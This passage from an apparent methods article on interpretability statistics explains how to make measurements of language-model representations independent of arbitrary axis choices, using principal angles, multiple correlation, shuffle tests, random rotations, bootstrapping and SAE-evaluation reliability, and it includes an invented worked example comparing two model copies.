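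The choice of score also matters in the dispute about GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on the logit difference. Wu and colleagues prefer interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate this accuracy from a random sample of inputs. The MLP direction had about a third of the residual-stream direction's effect on the logit difference (47% against 141%), but its accuracy was only about an eighteenth as high (4.2% against 74.8%).

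Wu and colleagues therefore regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They point out that halving the logit difference can barely change the output, for example by moving the correct word's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but GPT-2 started with a much larger logit difference, about 3.5 on average, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. A 47% reduction brings the odds down to about 6.5 to 1. The patch rarely changed the model's answer, so accuracy alone would hide this loss of confidence.

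## How can a measurement be made independent of arbitrary choices?

Interventions rarely single out one axis, but many claims can be made without choosing one. A researcher can often report a number that is the same for any choice of axes, or else show how much the number changes with that choice.

In an invented example, two copies of a language model, A and B, differ only in their training seed. A researcher runs PCA on each copy's activations for 100 emotion words and correlates the scores with human arousal ratings.

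| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in both copies | 30% | 12% | 11.5% |
| Correlation with arousal in A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with arousal in B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The researcher first reports that PC2 is an arousal axis in A and that B represents arousal only half as strongly. This conclusion is wrong, even though the difference looks significant in a standard test that treats the two correlations as independent (*p* = 0.0005).

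### Decide which changes shouldn't matter

The researcher should first write down the claim and list the changes that would leave it true, because those changes determine which quantity to compute.

| Claim | Changes that shouldn't matter | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| Some components contain arousal | Any invertible mix of those components | Multiple correlation on new inputs |
| Two analyses of one model found the same subspace | Turning the axes inside each subspace | Principal angles |
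| Two models arrange the inputs alike | Rotation and uniform scaling of each model | Procrustes or CKA |
| A certain neuron responds to arousal | Positive rescaling of the neuron | The neuron's own correlation |

It is best to state an arbitrary choice before seeing any results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, concedes that researchers can always set up a question so that the explanation they favour comes out best. Stating the choice at least lets readers recognise it as an assumption.

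The claim about A and B concerns how much arousal information the components contain, so rotating the axes shouldn't affect it. But PC2's correlation depends on the axes, and PC2 is poorly determined here. By North's rule, each eigenvalue is uncertain by 14% with 100 words, so the ranges for PC2's share of the variance (10.3% to 13.7%) and PC3's (9.9% to 13.1%) overlap. PC4 has only 6% of the variance, so the plane of PC2 and PC3 is much better determined than either axis.

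### Measure subspaces instead of axes

The multiple correlation between arousal and this plane is √(0.70² + 0.10²) = 0.71 in copy A and √(0.35² + 0.61²) = 0.70 in copy B. The apparent difference between the copies came almost entirely from the arbitrary direction of PC2.

Principal angles measure how two subspaces of one model, such as the planes found with two different word lists, are oriented relative to each other, regardless of the axes chosen within each subspace. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are perpendicular unit axes for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of *Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂. Rotating the axes within either subspace multiplies this matrix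 by a rotation matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

For example, suppose one plane contains the first two coordinate axes, and the other contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.94, 0.34). The planes share a line and tilt apart by 20 degrees around it, so the principal angles are 0 and 20 degrees. If the software returned the second plane's axes turned by 45 degrees within that plane, comparing the two first axes and the two second axes would give 45 and 48 degrees.

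Principal angles need a baseline, preferably the angles between subspaces that the same method finds for unrelated concepts. Random subspaces are a weaker baseline. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have principal angles of about 87 degrees on average, but two unrelated analyses of one model can find similar subspaces because both tend to pick up the directions in which its activations vary most.

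### What a rotated axis inherits

Multiple correlation also has to hold up on new data. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, prove that turning the axes doesn't change a regression's predictions for held-out inputs, meaning those left out of the fit. The proof is short:

1. Fit weights β that predict the rating from the component scores *T* of the training inputs.
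2. Rotate the scores to *TQ*. The best weights become *Q*ᵀβ, because *TQQ*ᵀβ = *T*β.
3. Apply the same rotation to the held-out scores *S*. The predictions are *SQQ*ᵀβ = *S*β, exactly as before.

Any correlation, error or *p*-value computed from those predictions is therefore unchanged. The proof covers ordinary regression, and ridge regression if the penalty is the same in every direction. It doesn't cover LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because that sum depends on the axes.

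Lenartowicz and Plisiecki warn that if a subspace predicts a rating better than chance, the significance applies to the subspace as a whole. A researcher may rotate its axes to make them easier to name, but no rotated axis has its own *p*-value.

An axis can help to predict an outcome without being the direction that produced it, as one of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's simulations shows. They constructed an outcome from two known directions, fitted two components, and rotated them with varimax. The second rotated axis barely resembled the second true direction, with an absolute cosine between 0.04 and 0.29. Yet its scores correlated with the outcome at 0.19 to 0.35, and a significance test rejected chance in 80% to 100% of runs.

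Another simulation used an outcome built from three directions in a 300-dimensional space. With more components, the fitted regression direction came closer to the one that ordinary regression finds using all the data's dimensions. The cosine between the two rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten. But the components matched the three original directions poorly, with average principal cosines of 0.28 to 0.35 for word embeddings. This makes sense because the outcome depends only on one weighted sum of the three directions, so it contains no information about how to split that sum into three.

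### Fix a named axis by a rule or an outside target

Sometimes a researcher needs a single axis, for example to steer a model. There are two defensible ways to choose it. The researcher can state a rule in advance, such as "apply varimax to the scores on PC2 and PC3, and make the end nearer to 'furious' positive", or fit the axis to data from outside the model, such as the arousal ratings.

In the example, regressing the ratings on the equal-variance scores gives an arousal axis 8 degrees from PC2 in A and 60 degrees from PC2 in B. To test these axes on words not used to fit them, the researcher divides the words into ten groups, runs both PCA and the regression on nine of them, and predicts the ratings for the tenth. Repeating this for each group gives a correlation between predicted and actual ratings of 0.67 in A and 0.66 in B, slightly below the 0.71 and 0.70 from fitting to all the words.

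Fitting models to a shared target can distort later comparisons between them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted image models to the same human odd-one-out judgements. The models' arrangements of the images typically correlated with each other at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much more strongly afterwards. Similarity between two axes fitted to the same ratings is therefore weak evidence that the models were alike before fitting.

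Aligning two models directly also needs held-out inputs. Kornblith and colleagues give the best rotation of *X* onto *Y* as *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *X*ᵀ*Y*. This rotation gives the closest match on the training inputs, even if part of that match is due to noise. To avoid this problem when comparing brain recordings from different people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) used one set of images to find shared directions and another to measure covariance along them. This estimate averages zero if the recordings don't vary with the images, whereas a standard decomposition of the same data never gives a negative covariance.

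But held-out inputs don't remove all inflation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) created pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation, fitted several kinds of map on 50,000 inputs, and scored them on new ones:

| True correlation | Rotation only | Rotation, then scaling each coordinate | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
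| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.748 |

A plausible cause is that a flexible map can shrink the directions that match badly, so they count for less in the score. Overfitting is unlikely with so many inputs and so few dimensions. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of brain recordings, similarly found in simulated data that agreement on held-out trials reached 0.837 after a flexible alignment, above the true agreement. The safest choice is therefore the least flexible map that the claim allows, which for two residual streams is usually a rotation.

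### Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fit

A score also needs a null distribution, the scores that the same analysis gives when the relation is absent. The simplest method is to shuffle the ratings among the words and repeat everything that used the ratings, including any choice of component or layer. After *B* shuffles, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

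Twenty shuffles are enough to get a *p*-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. In the example, the researcher runs 999 shuffles for each copy. The highest shuffled score is 0.30, below the actual scores of 0.67 and 0.66, so *p* = 0.001 for both.

Repeating the selection step matters because searching raises the best score. With 100 words and random ratings, a correlation with one component chosen in advance exceeds 0.20 in absolute value only 5% of the time. This 5% threshold rises to about 0.28 for the best of ten components, and to as much as 0.36 for the best of ten components in each of 20 layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an example from a BERT model with random weights, where some principal components correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at *p* < 0.05. According to the paper, correcting for the number of comparisons should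 remove these results.

Gröger and colleagues' correction for best-matching layers, described earlier, follows the same principle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, which preserves the resemblance between its layers. They then find the threshold τ that the best layer match exceeds in about 5% of shuffles. If the best match has a raw score *s*, out of a maximum of 1, its corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.60 and a raw score of 0.86 with a threshold of 0.72 both become 0.50. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because choosing the highest of many scores still inflates the result.

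Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but near-synonyms such as "furious" and "enraged" violate this assumption. Gröger and colleagues recommend using only shuffles that preserve such groups.

Shuffled labels also can't show whether the network learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained sentiment classifiers on the activations of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The classifiers for the trained model did better than guessing on every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from the classifiers for the random copies on any layer. Much of the sentiment information is presumably in the words themselves and survives random processing. Testing a claim about what a model learned therefore requires random weights as the baseline, though shuffled ratings are enough to test the more modest claim that activations contain arousal information.

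### Rotate the axes at random

The next check measures directly how much a score depends on the axes. Let *Z* be a table of scores on *k* components, each scaled to variance 1, and let *y* be the ratings:

```
observed = score(Z, y)
repeat for i = 1 to 1000:
    G = k-by-k table of independent Gaussian random numbers
    Q, U = QR decomposition of G
    flip each column of Q whose diagonal entry in U is negative
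    turned[i] = score(Z Q, y)
report observed, and the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of turned
```

The QR decomposition turns the random table into perpendicular unit axes, and the flips make every rotation equally likely. The function `score` should include every later step of the analysis. For the plane of PC2 and PC3, the check gives:

| Score | A | B | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles after rotation, in both copies |
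|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute correlation with the first axis | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.06, 0.50, 0.70 |
| Multiple correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | no change |

Both correlations in the first report are therefore ordinary results of choosing an axis at random in the same kind of plane. About a third of the directions in B's plane would have given a correlation below 0.35.

To test the choice of axes inside the plane, the rotation has to be applied after PCA. Rotating the original activations and then rerunning PCA would leave every score the same, so PC2 would appear reliable even though the choice of axes had not been tested. Rotating the activations is the right test for analyses that use the model's own coordinates, such as those that standardise each coordinate or select individual neurons.

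If a score is supposed to be invariant to rotation, any spread across random rotations larger than rounding error points to a mistake or a hidden dependence on the axes, such as a LASSO penalty. If it isn't supposed to be invariant, the spread shows how much the choice of axes could matter. But random rotation treats all axes as equally likely, which exaggerates the uncertainty when the eigenvalues are well separated.

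### Resample the inputs

Bootstrapping shows how far the data determine the axes. The researcher draws 100 words from the list at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and repeats the analysis. Each repeat takes little compute because it reuses the stored activations. All copies of a word must stay on the same side of any split between training and held-out words, or the model will be tested on words it was fitted to.

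After 1,000 resamples of A's words, the researcher finds these median changes:

| Object | Median angle from the original |
|---|---|
| PC2 | 41° |
| Plane of PC2 and PC3 (larger principal angle) | 20° |
| Arousal axis fitted to the ratings | 18° |

PC2 turns almost as much as a random axis in the plane would, while the fitted axis turns much less. The plane itself still tilts by twenty degrees, which is substantial, so establishing its exact position would require testing more words. The researcher also resamples the same words for both copies and compares their held-out correlations. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.10, which is compatible with a small difference but not with one copy representing arousal half as strongly as the other.

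### How much can the rest of the pipeline matter?

The axes are only one of the choices that can affect a score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) measured how several others affect a common method for evaluating SAEs. In this method, one language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and another scores how well the explanation predicts when the feature fires. Researchers use the average scores to decide which kind of SAE is easiest to interpret.

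The study used SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

- **Simulation** is the correlation between the feature's activations and those predicted from the explanation.
- **Detection** measures whether the scoring model can pick out the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** measures whether it can tell if the right words in a text have been marked.
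- **Purity** measures whether high activations occur only for the explained concept.

For each score, the researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, and a value near 0 means that the scores show no stable differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

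| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

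The random draw removed nearly all the consistency in most of the scores, even though it should matter least because it is a matter of chance. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. For both models and all four scores, these pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

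Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in the pipeline rather than in the SAEs. Their conclusion is convincing for papers that use different texts, because the mean simulation score for the same Pythia SAE ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections. It is less convincing for noise from random draws. If that noise is independent between features, averaging over 250 features divides its variance by 250, so a comparison of averages on the same texts could still be reliable. Caution is most warranted when a researcher selects individual features to study. The experiments used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model.

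They propose repeating the evaluation with several random draws and treating the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask that papers state the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the model that wrote the explanations. A report based on principal components could likewise state its word list, centring, scaling and number of components.

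### Give several measures and explain their disagreement

When the claim is about similarity between models, measures with different invariances can show what kind of difference there is. Suppose the researcher compares the first three components of A and B:

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.95 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.90 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 |
| Average absolute correlation of PC1 with PC1, PC2 with PC2 and PC3 with PC3 | 0.71 |

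Rotation doesn't affect the first three scores, which are all high, while the last depends on the axes and is much lower. This suggests that the copies arrange the words similarly but their axes are rotated differently. If so, rotating B's axes by 52 degrees within the plane of PC2 and PC3 should raise the last score to the level of the others. In this example it rises to 0.95.

Other patterns have other likely explanations:

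| Pattern | Likely explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| High CCA, low Procrustes and CKA | The same information, with different variances | Whiten both representations and recompute Procrustes |
| High CKA, lower Procrustes | The largest components match and smaller ones don't | Remove the largest components and recompute both |
| High neighbour overlap, low CKA | The same small groups, at different distances | Compare the distances between group averages |

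High scores on several similarity metrics are not independent evidence when they all come from the same activations. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) compares embeddings of scientific articles using a corrected CKA, Procrustes and a rank correlation of distances, and explicitly doesn't treat their agreement as independent replication. A second set of inputs or another pair of training seeds would provide better confirmation.

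The researcher can now replace the first report with this one:

> The plane of PC2 and PC3 predicts arousal ratings for new words about equally well in both copies (correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, against at most 0.30 with shuffled ratings). The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations is −0.08 to 0.10. We don't interpret PC2 alone, because it turns by a median of 41 degrees in A when we resample the words.

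The new report makes a weaker claim about axes and a stronger one about arousal. It doesn't claim that the models learned to represent arousal, since the researcher didn't compare them with untrained copies.

### Does invariance throw away real structure?

One objection is that this procedure removes whatever is special about a network's own coordinates. After a ReLU, for example, individual neurons can respond to particular concepts, but a rotation-invariant score would be the same if every neuron responded to an uninterpretable mixture of concepts. Raju's stability score depends on the coordinates for this reason.

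More invariance isn't always better. A score that always equals 1 is invariant to everything and measures nothing, and CCA comes close to this when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. A measurement's invariances should instead match the claim it supports. If the claim is about one neuron after a ReLU, the result shouldn't depend on the order of the neurons or on positive rescaling of their activations, but it should depend on rotation.

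The random-rotation check is still useful here, but now the result is expected to change after rotation. Suppose one of 512 neurons correlates at 0.80 with arousal over 100 words, and the others are unrelated to arousal and vary equally. After a random rotation of the layer, the best of the 512 new coordinates would typically reach only about 0.3, mostly by chance. This gap is good evidence that the layer's own axes are special for arousal. If the best coordinate correlated just as strongly after most rotations, the researcher could still say that the layer contains arousal information, but not that it has an arousal neuron.

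Two claims about the same activations can require different invariances. A measure of the information in a transformer's residual stream should not change under rotation, but a measure of the stream's extreme coordinates should be sensitive to rotation, because a rotation can remove them.
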